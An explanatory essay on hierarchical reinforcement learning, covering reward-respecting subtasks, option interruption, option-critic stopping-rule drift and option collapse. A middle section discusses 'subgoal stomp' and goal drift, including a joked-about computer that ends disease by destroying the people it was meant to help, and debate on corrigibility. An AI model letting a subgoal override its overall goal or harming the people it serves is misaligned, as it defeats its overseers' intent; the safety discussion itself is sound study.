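Instead of asking the designer for the value of each exit, an agent can use its own estimates. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a *reward-respecting subtask* as one in which the option maximises the task's own reward until it stops, plus a stopping value based on the estimated value of the state where it stops. In their main version, each subtask aims at some feature of the state, such as being in a hallway. The stopping value is

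z(s) = v̂(s) + (w̄ − w)x(s)

where v̂(s) is the estimated value of state s for the main task, x(s) is the strength of the feature, w is the feature's current weight in the value estimate, and w̄ is a higher weight chosen for the subtask. The second term is a bonus for stopping where the feature is strong. Without it, the subtask would be roughly the main task over again and would add nothing new.

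If the value estimates are correct and the option earns the same bonus b in either doorway, the near door is worth −3 − 12 + b and the far door −5 − 6 + b, so the far door is better by 4 whatever the bonus. If another option earns its bonus only at the near door, the robot goes there once b exceeds 4, because −15 + b is then higher than −11. The bonus is in effect the most task reward that the robot may give up to reach the option's subgoal. If the value estimates are exact and the agent behaves optimally afterwards, such an option reduces the total task reward by at most b on average, whereas a pure subgoal reward has no such limit.

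The paper's first experiment used two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the second room gave a reward of 1, and each step on a grey patch between the start and the hallway gave a reward of -1. The best route goes round the patch and has a return of 0.843. An option for reaching the hallway by the shortest path crosses the patch, while the reward-respecting option goes round it. Sutton, Machado and colleagues gave a planner the single moves plus one of these options and measured how quickly its estimate for the start state became correct. The reward-respecting option made planning much faster, and the shortest-path option made it slower than having no option. The planner still found the best policy in every case, because it could ignore a bad option and use single moves. A subgoal that doesn't serve the task therefore only wastes computing time for such an agent, but it makes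 every trip worse for the robot with a single way of leaving its room.

As predicted, the size of the bonus affected the option's path. With w̄ at 1 the option avoided the patch, at 100 it took the shortest path across the patch, and at 10 its behavior was in between. Even at 1, the bonus could lead the option away from the goal. The option turned back to the hallway from nearby cells in the second room instead of going on. The gate then has to avoid choosing the option in those cells.

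A second experiment used four hallway options in a four-room grid with unreliable moves, like the one in the 1999 options paper. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, then *eigenoptions* (derived from the layout of the environment without regard to reward), and last the options learned by option-critic. Planning with single moves alone started slowly and ended slightly ahead of all of these, but the lead may not be significant, because the measure was the planner's own estimate and several methods overshot the highest possible value. Option-critic trains only on the task's reward, so its options can't be pursuing anything else, but it adds no separate stopping bonuses and rarely learned four distinct, useful options. Keeping the task's reward therefore protects the overall goal but doesn't ensure that the agent has useful subgoals.

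The experiments used small grids, and the researchers chose the hallways as subgoals. In the two-room experiment, the agent also learned the options while every estimated value for the main task was still zero. The result therefore shows the benefit of counting rewards on the way to the subgoal, but it hardly tests the value of the state where the option stops, which determines the choice between the two doors. With those values at zero, a reward-respecting option would also take the near door. It improves only as the agent learns what lies beyond each door. Because its behaviour changes with the estimates, an engineer who tested it early in training would have to test it again.

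### Subgoal stomp

AI safety writers worried about subgoals for a different reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) lists "subgoal stomp" as one way an AI designed to be friendly could fail. The wiki article *Subgoal Stomp* defines it as a subgoal replacing a supergoal, or overall goal. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a system should value a subgoal only while it predicts that the subgoal will lead to the supergoal. After a stomp, the system values the subgoal for its own sake. Later writers use "goal drift" for a related problem in language-model agents.

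Yudkowsky (2001) also used the phrase in an email, *Re: Singurapture*, for something slightly different. Another writer had joked about a computer whose solution to AIDS and the conflict in the Middle East is to eliminate "carbon-based bipeds". The computer may still have its original goals, but it pursues peace and the end of disease by destroying the people who were meant to benefit from them.

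The two-door robot resembles the second case but is milder. Its option adds four steps to the trip, but it ends at the door and returns control. For a subgoal to take over completely, either the option must never return control or the gate must start choosing it for its own sake. Dietterich describes a bug that comes close to the first. In his maze, the designer might write the subtask for the right-hand room so that it ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. This looks natural because the left-hand subtask also ends at the doors. But from most cells a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot leaves. The gate then starts the left-hand subtask, which sends the robot back, and the cycle repeats forever. Each option ends as designed and the gate still has the right goal, but none of its options would reach that goal.

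An earlier version of *Subgoal Stomp* argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would not let its goals shift, because most changes to its final goals would make its present ones less likely to be fulfilled. It added that a bug might still cause a shift. This argument works only if the upper level can foresee and prevent changes to itself, which a gate that training adjusts after every delivery cannot do.

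### The case for friendlier subgoals

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that a subgoal, properly understood, carries implicit constraints against making the other subgoals much harder, because it is an instrumental goal, pursued only for the sake of another. Their example is someone who cares about nothing except baking a chocolate cake. If the baker runs out of cocoa powder and goes to buy some, it is not fine for the oven to melt or the eggs to break on the way, because the cake still needs them. Once the cake is done, it is fine for the oven to melt.

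Wentworth and Lorell extend this to a restaurant whose chefs all care only about its long-term success. A chef baking a cake doesn't know what the next customers will order, so he should avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools that any likely dish might need. Working alongside other chefs also requires him to be predictable and keep them informed, so he should put the eggs back where they will look for them or tell them where the eggs are. Wentworth and Lorell think these constraints capture much of what safety researchers call *corrigibility*, roughly an agent's willingness to let others correct it. They also suggest building an AI that has no final goal and only avoids interfering with subgoals that many different agents share, such as having money or clean plates.

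A feudal worker has none of these constraints. It gets the same pseudo-reward for the cocoa whether or not the eggs survive, and it has no information about the cake because of information hiding. Getting cocoa is a final goal for the worker, even if it is only a subgoal for the manager. So the argument correctly describes how a reasoner that can see the whole task should treat a subgoal, but it doesn't follow that a module trained on a subgoal will behave that way.

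Reward-respecting subtasks come much closer. Broken eggs lower the value of the state in which the baker returns with the cocoa, so training an option with that value favors protecting them. Likewise, the warehouse robot's FETCH would lose value by reaching the crate quickly with a nearly empty battery. But this protects only what the value estimate takes into account. If the estimate leaves out the eggs, breaking them carries no penalty, and Dietterich's subtasks are efficient because they ignore as much of the state as they can. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to specify the implicit constraints exactly. They suggest training a system alongside many copies of itself or other systems, but report no experiment.

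In a reply, Max Harms notes that the other chefs work towards the same ends, and that the point about being predictable and visible applies only to them. Wentworth and Lorell had already conceded that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. They answer that avoiding harm to widely useful resources would protect most people's subgoals, including the driver's. How well this works depends on how much of what people want requires those shared resources. The restaurant example assumes that much of it does, but can't show this.

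The two sides differ most over what the upper level can do. A subgoal undermines the goal it is meant to serve when the upper level has lost control of the subgoal or never checked its effects on everything else. In Wentworth and Lorell's account, subgoals don't undermine the overall goal because that goal still applies while the agent pursues them. Harms agrees that a subprocess is under some pressure to be corrigible, but he adds that the part of the agent pursuing the final goal must be able to abort or modify the subprocess's actions without constantly supervising it. The warehouse robot's gate can't abort or modify an option, since it runs only after the option has stopped.

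## What is lost when an agent commits to a subgoal?

The warehouse robot's gate has to wait because the robot works by *commitment*, which means it follows a chosen option without reconsidering until the option's own stopping rule fires. Commitment lets people use an option's label to predict what the robot will do until the option stops. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". People can follow and correct the robot's decisions at that level, which would be very hard to do from the forces at its joints.

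The drawback of commitment is that the robot keeps pursuing its subgoal after the world has changed. Suppose the robot has charged to 60 per cent when the last order of the day comes in. The delivery takes 44 actions and uses 44 points of charge, so the robot could leave at once, but RECHARGE runs for eight more steps. With γ at 0.99, leaving at once is worth about 0.65, as in the robot's first run, while waiting for a full battery reduces the value to 0.99⁵¹, or about 0.60.

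### Switching when another option is worth more

*Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, by Sutton, Singh and colleagues, addresses a common problem in robotics, in which an engineer already has a set of working controllers and must decide how to switch among them. The 1999 options paper by Sutton and colleagues gives a rule for when to switch. Let Q(s, o) be the expected return from continuing option o in state s, and V(s) the expected return if the gate chooses again in s. Both values assume that the agent commits to every option it starts from then on. The rule is to interrupt o whenever Q(s, o) is less than V(s). In the example, Q(s, o) is 0.60 and V(s) is 0.65, so the robot leaves the dock.

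By the *interruption theorem*, this rule never lowers the expected return from any state, and raises it from any state where there is some chance that the agent will interrupt an option. To see why, suppose the agent interrupts one option and commits to all the later ones. It behaves as before until the interruption, then chooses again, which has a higher expected return than Q, the expected return of continuing. The same argument applies to each later option, so interrupting throughout can't lower the return either. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the interruption method to agents that maximise average reward per step instead of discounted return.

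Interruption also takes little extra computation, because an agent that has planned with its options already has the values it needs to compare. Sutton and colleagues tested interruption on a navigation task with seven landmarks and a controller for driving to each. The best committed route ran from landmark to landmark and took 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cut the corners and took 474 steps, against 425 for the best possible route. In another task, a controller had to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought the mass to a stop at 1, and another took it on to 2. Committing to both took over 200 steps, while switching before the stop took 121. In both tasks, the agent saved time by not finishing its subgoals, so an observer would have been wrong to expect it to reach each landmark or stop at 1.

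The guarantee holds only if the values are correct. If the robot has rarely driven on a low battery and overestimates the value of FETCH, it may leave the dock at 40 per cent and run out of power four actions short of completing the delivery. A robot committed to charging would have used the same faulty estimate only after its battery was full. Commitment can therefore protect an agent from errors in its estimates, because the agent acts on them less often.

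### Two sources of loss

The interruption rule makes better use of a gate that has already learned its choices. In their October preprint *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) also consider whether the gate learned the right choices.

Liu and Jing point out that an option's stopping rule has two functions. It determines when the option's task ends, and therefore which rewards count towards that task in training. It also determines when the gate decides again. Liu and Jing separate these functions. RECHARGE can keep "battery full" as the end of its task, so it still learns to fill the battery, while the gate can take over at any step.

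This separation divides the loss from commitment into two parts. *Execution loss* is the return lost when an agent whose gate was trained for commitment also runs with commitment, instead of reconsidering its subgoal at every step. *Policy loss* is the further return lost because the gate learned choices that suit a committed agent.

In the example, a robot starts near the bottom right corner of a small grid and must reach the top left corner. A block of obstacles leaves two routes around it. Each move adds a penalty of 1, without discounting. The gate picks a subgoal exactly five moves away, and the lower level takes the shortest path to it. When the robot arrives at the bottom left corner, it has an even chance of being carried two cells up. When it arrives at the bottom right corner, it has an even chance of being carried to the top right corner.

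| Gate trained for | Agent run with | Way round | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| reconsidering | reconsidering | right | −8 |
| commitment | reconsidering | left | −11 |
| commitment | commitment | left | −12 |
| reconsidering | commitment | right | −14 |

The gate trained for commitment sends the robot left, with the cell just above the bottom left corner as its first subgoal. If the jump happens, the robot lands one cell past this subgoal and steps back to reach it, so the trip takes twelve moves with or without the jump. If the same gate can change the subgoal at every step, it picks a new one after the jump and the robot keeps going. The trip then takes ten moves with the jump and twelve without, or eleven on average.

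The gate trained for reconsidering sends the robot right instead, because it can use the longer jump. The robot reaches the bottom right corner in one move. If the jump fails, it steps off the corner and back on to try again, which takes two moves. It needs one extra try on average, and the top right corner is five moves from the goal, so the expected total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 moves.

When the same gate runs with commitment, its first subgoal is halfway up the right-hand side. A robot that jumps to the top right corner, five moves from the goal, therefore walks four cells back down to the subgoal before climbing up again. This trip always takes fourteen moves.

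Commitment adds four moves in total, worsening the result from −8 to −12. One of those moves is execution loss and the other three are policy loss. An engineer could remove the execution loss without any retraining, but would have to retrain the gate to remove the policy loss. Adding commitment to a gate trained without it gives the worst of the four results, −14, which is a risk for anyone who adds commitment to make a finished system easier to follow.

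### When reconsidering at every step is best

Liu and Jing prove that the four returns always come in this order, allowing for ties, when the agent has two levels and the environment is Markov. Reconsidering is at least as good as commitment because an optimal gate can choose the option already running again.

With more levels, this argument also requires that every choice open to a lower task be open to the task at the top. Otherwise the top level may be unable to choose to continue what the robot is already doing. Liu and Jing give a multilevel counterexample in which reconsidering from above lowers the return because the lower tasks have their own rewards.

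A version of the warehouse robot with three levels shows how this can happen. The top level chooses a job, such as DELIVER, the job chooses a route, and the route controls the wheels. DELIVER's own reward counts only time, while the reward for the whole task also penalises driving through the packing area. The robot is halfway along a quiet route when the route through the packing area becomes slightly faster. Under the whole task's reward, finishing the quiet route is worth −6 and switching is worth −9. If the top level reconsiders, its best choice is still DELIVER, which then picks the route through the packing area. With commitment, the robot would have stayed on the quiet route. The conflict comes from rewarding each level by its own measure, as in Dietterich's recursive optimality.

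In such a hierarchy, reconsidering at every step isn't always safe. Another of Liu and Jing's theorems covers a more selective rule, similar to the one from 1999, under which a higher level takes over only where doing so raises the value of the task being judged.

### The experiments

Liu and Jing trained option-critic agents in a four-room grid with two kinds of disturbance. In one, a move could slip to a neighbouring cell. In the other, it could carry the agent to a random free cell anywhere in the grid. These are the mean numbers of steps to the goal when the disturbance had a probability of one third, with standard deviations over ten policies in brackets:

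| Setting | Trained and run with commitment | Same policies, reconsidering | Trained for reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 options | 48.8 (38.8) | 41.8 (35.1) | 16.5 (1.8) |
| Slips, 8 options | 28.9 (4.4) | 23.4 (3.2) | 16.8 (2.1) |
| Random jumps, 4 options | 138.4 (34.6) | 110.2 (29.9) | 72.7 (17.3) |
| Random jumps, 8 options | 131.3 (27.7) | 104.8 (18.5) | 69.1 (11.6) |

Reconsidering cut the mean by 6 to 28 per cent without retraining across all twelve combinations of disturbance, probability and number of options, and training for it cut the mean further every time. The last column doesn't measure policy loss alone, because the theory changes one gate and holds everything below it fixed, while this training method also changed the options. In the first row, the spread is nearly as large as the mean in every column but the last, which suggests that a few badly trained policies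 account for much of the improvement.

They also tested agents in which a manager sets target positions for a lower level. A simulated four-legged "ant" had to reach a random place on a map, and every ten steps it had a 10 per cent chance of being moved somewhere else. Letting the trained manager reconsider at every step raised the success rate from 49.1 to 72.1 per cent. Without the random moves, the rate rose only from 91.7 to 94.0 per cent, and gains on two other undisturbed tasks were similarly small. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, further training that allowed reconsidering raised the mean return by 0.5 per cent with two options and 7.4 per cent with eight. Both gains were small compared with the spread between runs.

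So the benefit of reconsidering a subgoal is clearest when events the agent could not have foreseen often follow its choice. Liu and Jing also warn that other algorithms may do worse when switched to reconsidering, especially if the upper level is still far from optimal. These are early results from a single preprint.

Commitment remained useful during training. In the two settings the paper highlights, agents that reconsidered from the first episode learned worse than agents that committed. An interrupted option doesn't finish its task, and another option supplies the actions that follow, so the experience is less useful for training the interrupted option. Liu and Jing therefore recommend committing while the agent gathers experience, estimating the gate's values as if it would reconsider, and reconsidering once the agent is in use.

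### What an observer can still forecast

In the grid example, the schedule with the best return is also the hardest to forecast. The committed robot always takes twelve moves, whatever happens at the corner. The robot with the best return takes six moves on half its trips, eight on a quarter, ten on an eighth, and more than twelve on a sixteenth.

The subgoals also stop being informative. On the best robot's last four moves, its gate selects four different cells, all beyond the goal, and the robot reaches none of them. An engineer reading the log would know the active subgoal at every moment, but she could infer only the direction of the next move from it. She could still predict that the robot will end up at the overall goal, which it pursues more effectively than the committed robot does.

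Commitment doesn't always make it possible to predict when an agent will reach its subgoal either. In one run, a random move displaced the ant at step 10, and under commitment it barely moved until step 23. Liu and Jing suggest that the lower level could not act effectively on a subgoal that was suddenly so far away. An observer would have known the ant's subgoal but would have been wrong to expect the ant to reach it soon.

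### Reconsidering at set times or on set events

The interruption theorem holds even if the agent interrupts at only some of the moments when it would gain. If the values are correct, its return is still at least as high as with full commitment. A designer could therefore compromise, for example by requiring the new option to be better by some margin, so that the robot doesn't abandon its subgoal for a trivial gain or because of a small error in its estimates.

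Klissarov and colleagues describe checking every k steps as a compromise between reconsidering at every step (k = 1) and committing to an option for its full length. An observer can rely on the current option until the next check. How much return this recovers depends on when the checks happen. In Liu and Jing's grid, the jump on the left comes on the fourth move. For the gate trained for commitment, checking after every fourth move would recover the whole execution loss, but checking after every fifth would recover none because the robot would already have stepped back.

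Liu and Jing explain that a manager holding each subgoal for a fixed number of steps usually learns the subgoal's value only for its full duration, so it can't compare a half-finished subgoal with a new one. Adding the elapsed time to the description of the subgoal makes this comparison possible, which the manager needs in order to reconsider early.

An option can also stop on particular events, as the docking option does when the charger is out of sight, and Sutton and colleagues let options time out. Suppose the robot in the grid goes right and commits to each subgoal unless a jump occurs. It takes six moves with the jump and fourteen without, or ten on average, compared with twelve under full commitment and eight under constant reconsideration. An observer who has seen whether the jump happened can forecast the rest of the trip exactly. This works only while the stopping rules stay as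 the designer wrote them, and training can make them drift. The robot will also carry on through any change the designer left off the list.

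## What happens to the gates when they are trained for reward?

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes an algorithm that learns the sub-policies, their stopping rules and the values the gate uses to choose among them, all from the return of the whole task. The designer sets only the number of options.

### How option-critic learns

Part of the algorithm, the *critic*, estimates the values Q(s, o) and V(s) that the interruption rule compares. It also estimates Q(s, o, a), the expected return if option o takes action a in state s. Each time the agent acts, the algorithm goes through four steps:

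1. The critic compares its estimate for the action just taken with the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state s′, and corrects the estimate. The value of s′ allows for both possibilities: the option continues with probability 1 − β(s′), or it stops with probability β(s′) and the best available option takes over.
2. The running option's sub-policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates above that option's average.
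3. The termination function changes β(s′) by comparing Q(s′, o) with V(s′), the value of letting the gate choose again.
4. The option stops or continues at random, according to β(s′). If it stops, the gate usually picks the option with the highest value, and occasionally picks one at random in order to explore.

In this version the gate learns nothing of its own, because it reads its choices off the critic's values.

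Bacon and colleagues tested the algorithm in the four-room grid. They moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, and over 350 runs the option-critic agent recovered faster on average than two agents without options. Its options were most likely to stop near the doorways, where a designer would probably have put the subgoals. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one mainly for moving up and the other for moving down. Later researchers extended the method to more than two levels and to options that learn where they may start, according to a survey by Klissarov and colleagues.

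### Why the stopping probability drifts upwards

The third step moves β in proportion to V(s′) − Q(s′, o). It uses the same comparison as the interruption rule, but changes the option for all later runs as well as the present one.

Suppose three options are worth 0.70, 0.66 and 0.50 in some state. If the gate always picks the best option, V is 0.70. If the second option is running when the agent reaches this state, its β rises in proportion to the difference between V and the option's value, which is 0.04. For the third option, the difference is 0.20. For the best option, it is zero, so β does not change. No option can be worth more than the best one, so the update can raise β when the running option is not the best, but it can never lower β.

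Exploration weakens this result slightly. Bacon and colleagues define V as the average value over the gate's possible choices, and a gate that picks at random one time in ten lowers V to 0.692. The best option's β then falls in proportion to 0.008. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which applies option-critic to routers inside neural networks, describes this downward push as the way options become longer. In the example, though, the downward push is only a quarter as strong as the upward push on the second option's β.

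Errors in the estimates make the drift worse. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues point out in *The Termination Critic* (2019) that noise alone often makes another option look better during training. Each such error raises β, and the update does little or nothing to lower it again when the critic later corrects the error.

Bacon and colleagues expected options to become shorter during training, since single actions are enough to solve any MDP and an agent can therefore maximize return without long options. In their Atari experiments they added 0.01 to Q(s′, o) − V(s′), so that the termination probability β would fall even when continuing an option was worth slightly less than choosing again, by a margin under 0.01.

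### The two forms of option collapse

*Option collapse* is the loss of an agent's temporal structure, and it can happen in two opposite ways. In the first, every option lasts about one step. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) found that without a countermeasure, the stopping probability in Atari games soon reached 100 per cent. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) measured an average option length of 1.46 steps in a four-room grid.

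In the second form, one option never terminates, so the agent is an end-to-end policy with an unused gate. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* shows an example in which a single option covers the robot's entire path.

Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, came close to this result with simulated walking and running bodies. They gave each agent two options and penalized it for switching. In the standard tasks, the agent used one option to gain momentum at the start and never used it again. When they put slippery blocks in the path of a one-legged hopper, the agent used one option to hop along clear ground and both options to get past a block. Training probably kept both options in use because this task has two visibly different parts.

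An engineer who checks only the agent's return could miss either form of collapse. Agents that used their second option only at the start still did better than agents without options in most of the standard tasks.

### Testing whether the stopping rule matters

In the four-room grid, option-critic reaches the goal faster as the number of options grows. This improvement could come from the additional separate sub-policies or from the gate having more decisions to make, although readers have often taken it as evidence that longer behaviours help an agent learn. Liu and Jing (2026) separated these effects in *When Do Options Help?*, which came out in September, before their work on commitment.

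The termination update ultimately leads to a rule that stops an option unless continuing is worth more than choosing again. This rule provably either does nothing or can block exploration.

The stopping rule does not help the agent decide when to stop if the rule and the gate use the same value estimates and V is the highest of them. The running option's estimated value can then equal V but never exceed it, so the rule stops the option at every step. If that option is still the best, the gate picks it again. The agent therefore behaves exactly like one with β, the probability of stopping, fixed at 1 everywhere.

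An agent can get stuck on a worse option when the gate explores but the stopping rule doesn't. In Liu and Jing's example, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a bad option always gives 0.5. The agent tries each option twice, ending with the bad one. With probability 1/16, both trials of the good option give 0, so the agent estimates its value at 0. The gate adds a bonus for options with few trials, so it would soon select the good option again. But the stopping rule compares the raw estimates, 0.5 and 0, and never stops the bad option. The agent then loses an average of 0.25 per step forever.

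Over a million steps, this agent's expected loss is at least 15,600 points, compared with at most about 890 for an agent that stops its option at every step. A gate that explores by random choice, as option-critic's does, should face the same obstacle, because it can choose only after an option has stopped. Liu and Jing also show that starting each episode with a fresh choice does not always solve the problem. The interruption theorem does not apply here, because it assumes correct values and a fixed gate.

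The block can also be useful when the best option is already running, because it keeps the agent from wasting steps on worse ones. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that a learned stopping rule always makes an agent worse.

Liu and Jing used a grid of 104 free cells with the goal in the east doorway. They trained agents for 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, under five versions of the dynamics: undisturbed moves, two rates of random slips and two rates of random jumps. Each condition had 350 matched training runs. They then froze each trained agent, switched off exploration inside the options, and calculated the exact expected number of steps to the goal. This avoids one problem with ordinary training curves, where a good policy can look bad because the agent is still exploring.

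The decisive test was to force every option to stop after every step, which leaves the agent with several sub-policies but no lasting behaviours. These are the results when each step cost 1:

| Options | Expected steps, learned stopping rule | Expected steps, forced to stop every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Both agents improved about eightfold, and the differences between the columns are small enough to be due to chance. Longer behaviours can't explain the improvement, because the agents in the last column had none.

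The results were less uniform when the agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, as in the original experiments. Liu and Jing measured the last 100 training episodes, with exploration still on. With two options, the learned stopping rule reduced the number of steps by between 12 and 24 per cent in all five versions of the grid. With four options it made little difference, and with eight it increased the number of steps by between 11 and 37 per cent. This is consistent with the proof, since a gate with eight options requires more exploration. But because the learned rule helped with two options, Liu and Jing's claim that it contributes nothing is too strong for that setting.

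They repeated the comparison with neural networks in two continuous versions of the grid. With eight options, the learned rule appeared to take 29 per cent fewer steps in one version and 16 per cent more in the other, but both results had wide margins of error that included zero. The neural experiments therefore neither confirm nor contradict the pattern.

### States locked on a wrong action

Liu and Jing traced the benefit of having more options, which longer behaviours don't explain, to a fault in the sub-policies that they call *policy necrosis*. In many states, a sub-policy gets stuck on a wrong action and stops learning.

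The fault comes from the learning rate and the *temperature* used in the original grid experiments. A sub-policy keeps a preference number for each action, divides these numbers by the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. When the temperature is low, a small difference in preference makes one action almost certain. The temperature was 0.001 and the learning rate was 0.25, so training multiplied every estimated advantage by 0.25/0.001 = 250.

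If a sub-policy starts with four equally likely moves and the first one it tries appears better than average by 0.008, the update raises the score that sets that move's probability to 250 × 0.008 = 2 above each of the others. The move's probability is then e²/(e² + 3), or about 0.71. With an advantage of 0.032 instead, the lead would be 8 and the probability about 0.999.

Once the probability of one move reaches about 0.999, the agent tries another move about once in a thousand visits. The update for the chosen move also shrinks towards zero as its probability approaches 1, so even repeated failure hardly changes that probability. The critic's estimates are almost uninformative early in training, so the move that scores highest in the first comparison is close to arbitrary.

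Liu and Jing could count the affected states because they knew the shortest path from every cell. They classed an option as necrotic in a cell if its preferred move did not lead closer to the goal. In the version with frequent random jumps and a cost for each step, a typical option was necrotic in about 59 per cent of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. What changed was the share of cells in which every option was necrotic:

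| Options | All options wrong, measured | All options wrong, if each move were random | Gate picks a wrong option although a right one exists | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 15.6% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

The third column is calculated from the layout of the grid. Two of the four moves lead closer to the goal in 65 of the 103 cells, and only one does in the other 38. A sub-policy that picked a move at random in each cell and kept to it would be wrong 59.2 per cent of the time, and eight such sub-policies would all be wrong in 3.9 per cent of cells. The measured figures are nearly identical, so the sub-policies seem to have learned almost nothing in this setting.

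Liu and Jing reach a slightly different conclusion, that options trained together tend to fail together. They base this on a calculation that eight independent options would all fail in only 1.5 per cent of cells. But the calculation treats every cell as equally hard. Allowing for the 38 cells with only one good move accounts for the whole difference between the calculated and observed rates.

More options therefore help by making it more likely that at least one is right. With eight arbitrary moves available in each cell, at least one usually is, and the gate can learn to choose it. But the gate isn't very good at this. With eight options, it chose a wrong one in 42.7 per cent of cells when a right one was available. It was right in about 53 per cent of cells overall, compared with 41 per cent for a gate that chose at random.

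### Repairing one option

If necrosis is the cause, an agent that explores inside its options should need fewer options. Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes with the reward of 1 at the goal, then made two copies of each. One copy continued as before, while the other took a random action one time in ten. They switched off the random actions before the final evaluation, so any difference had to come from what the agents had learned.

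With a single option, the unchanged copies needed 306.7 steps on average and the copies that explored needed 55.4. Exploring improved the result in all 350 pairs. Without the repair, an agent needed eight options to do about as well, at 56.4 steps. The repair helped less as the number of options grew, and with eight options it made the result slightly worse, at 60.4 steps.

Extra options can hurt performance once the sub-policies work. When each step gave a reward of −1, agents that had ended their options at every step and explored within them throughout training needed 36.5 steps with one option and 85.0 with eight. With more options, each sub-policy gets a smaller share of the experience, and the gate has more sub-policies to tell apart.

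Exploration also repaired single options in the neural versions. Without random actions, the agents took 977 and 970 steps in the two environments, close to the limit of 1,000. Adding random actions cut this to 299 and 250. One of these environments used a temperature of 0.5, so the failure doesn't require the extreme setting of 0.001.

It is hard to say how common necrosis is in larger systems, because the test requires a list of the correct actions in each state, and nobody has one for a busy warehouse. Bacon and colleagues also used a different method for their Atari agents, with a penalty for sub-policies that became nearly deterministic. That penalty works against the kind of locking that Liu and Jing found, so the 59 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to those agents.

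### Charging for a change of option

The best-known remedy for one-step options is the *deliberation cost* of Harb and colleagues. They argue that options are worth having because choosing takes time and computing power, and that an agent should therefore pay a charge η each time an option stops. This adds η to the option's advantage in the termination update, so β now moves in proportion to

−(Q(s′, o) − V(s′) + η)

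When the three options are worth 0.70, 0.66 and 0.50 and the charge is 0.05, β falls for the first two and rises for the third. An option can keep control as long as it is within 0.05 of the best, so the charge works like the margin a designer could add to the interruption rule.

The charge clearly changed the agent's behaviour in Amidar, a game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid. Options had ended at every step without the charge, but with it an option ran along a stretch of the grid and ended at certain intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. Harb and colleagues consider this behaviour more interpretable, since a person can follow the agent's course from a few choices.

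The right charge is hard to find. In the version that counted only the immediate charge, a charge of η = 0.02 raised scores in all four games: from 512 to 880 in Amidar, 1,950 to 5,400 in Asterix, 395 to 430 in Breakout, and 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. When the agent also took future charges into account, the Asterix score was 700 with η = 0.010 and 8,700 with η = 0.025. A given charge has more effect in a game with smaller rewards. Klissarov and colleagues had this problem with their walking bodies and suggested learning the charge instead.

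Training the charge on the return doesn't work. Ammoura and colleagues show that a charge can only reduce the return, so an agent that can set its own charge does best by setting it to zero. They therefore calculate the charge separately, as the amount by which the running option beats its best alternative. In the example, the best option would have a charge of 0.04 and the others would have none.

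They compared this method with a fixed charge and with a duration-based charge, which falls as an option gets longer. These are the averages over ten training runs in a four-room grid:

| Charge for stopping | Average option length | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 26.6 |
| Fixed, η = 0.01 | 2.33 | 30.2 |
| Duration-based | 27.28 | 68.7 |
| Value gap | 2.99 | 19.1 |

The longest options would be the easiest for an observer to follow, but they produced the longest paths. The value-gap charge gave the shortest paths, with options that still lasted only three steps. This isn't surprising, because the charge applies only while the running option is the best, and a gate that picks the best option would have chosen it again. The charge mostly replaces repeated choices of the same option with uninterrupted running, and it doesn't keep the agent on an option once another looks better.

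In a continuous task where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, the same method adapted faster when the goal moved. The agent succeeded in 52 per cent of the first ten episodes after the move, compared with 18 per cent with the fixed penalty and 15 per cent with the duration-based one. With only ten runs and standard deviations of at least 27 points, the size of this advantage is uncertain. Ammoura and colleagues add that their results don't show that the options have distinct meanings.

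### Training options to end in predictable places

The Termination Critic removes the return from the stopping rule altogether. The sub-policies still learn from reward, but the termination function learns to make the option's final state predictable. Harutyunyan and colleagues measure this with *entropy*:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the option ends in state x, and the sum runs over all possible end states. With logarithms to base 2, an option that ends equally often in four places has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that always ends in the same place has an entropy of 0.

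The probabilities combine all the states in which the option starts. An option that stops immediately therefore scores badly, even though its end state is perfectly predictable from its starting state, because its end states are as scattered as its starting states. To score well, the option has to finish in the same small region wherever it starts. The objective thus discourages the first form of collapse without a penalty that someone has to tune.

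Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the Termination Critic on images of a four-room grid, with a goal that moved among eight places every twenty episodes. The gate could observe the goal's location, but the options could not. The Termination Critic mostly produced options that stopped in small, distinct regions. Option-critic with a deliberation cost tended to produce stopping probabilities close to 0 everywhere or close to 1 everywhere, the two forms of collapse. The Termination Critic also learned the task better across the settings they tried.

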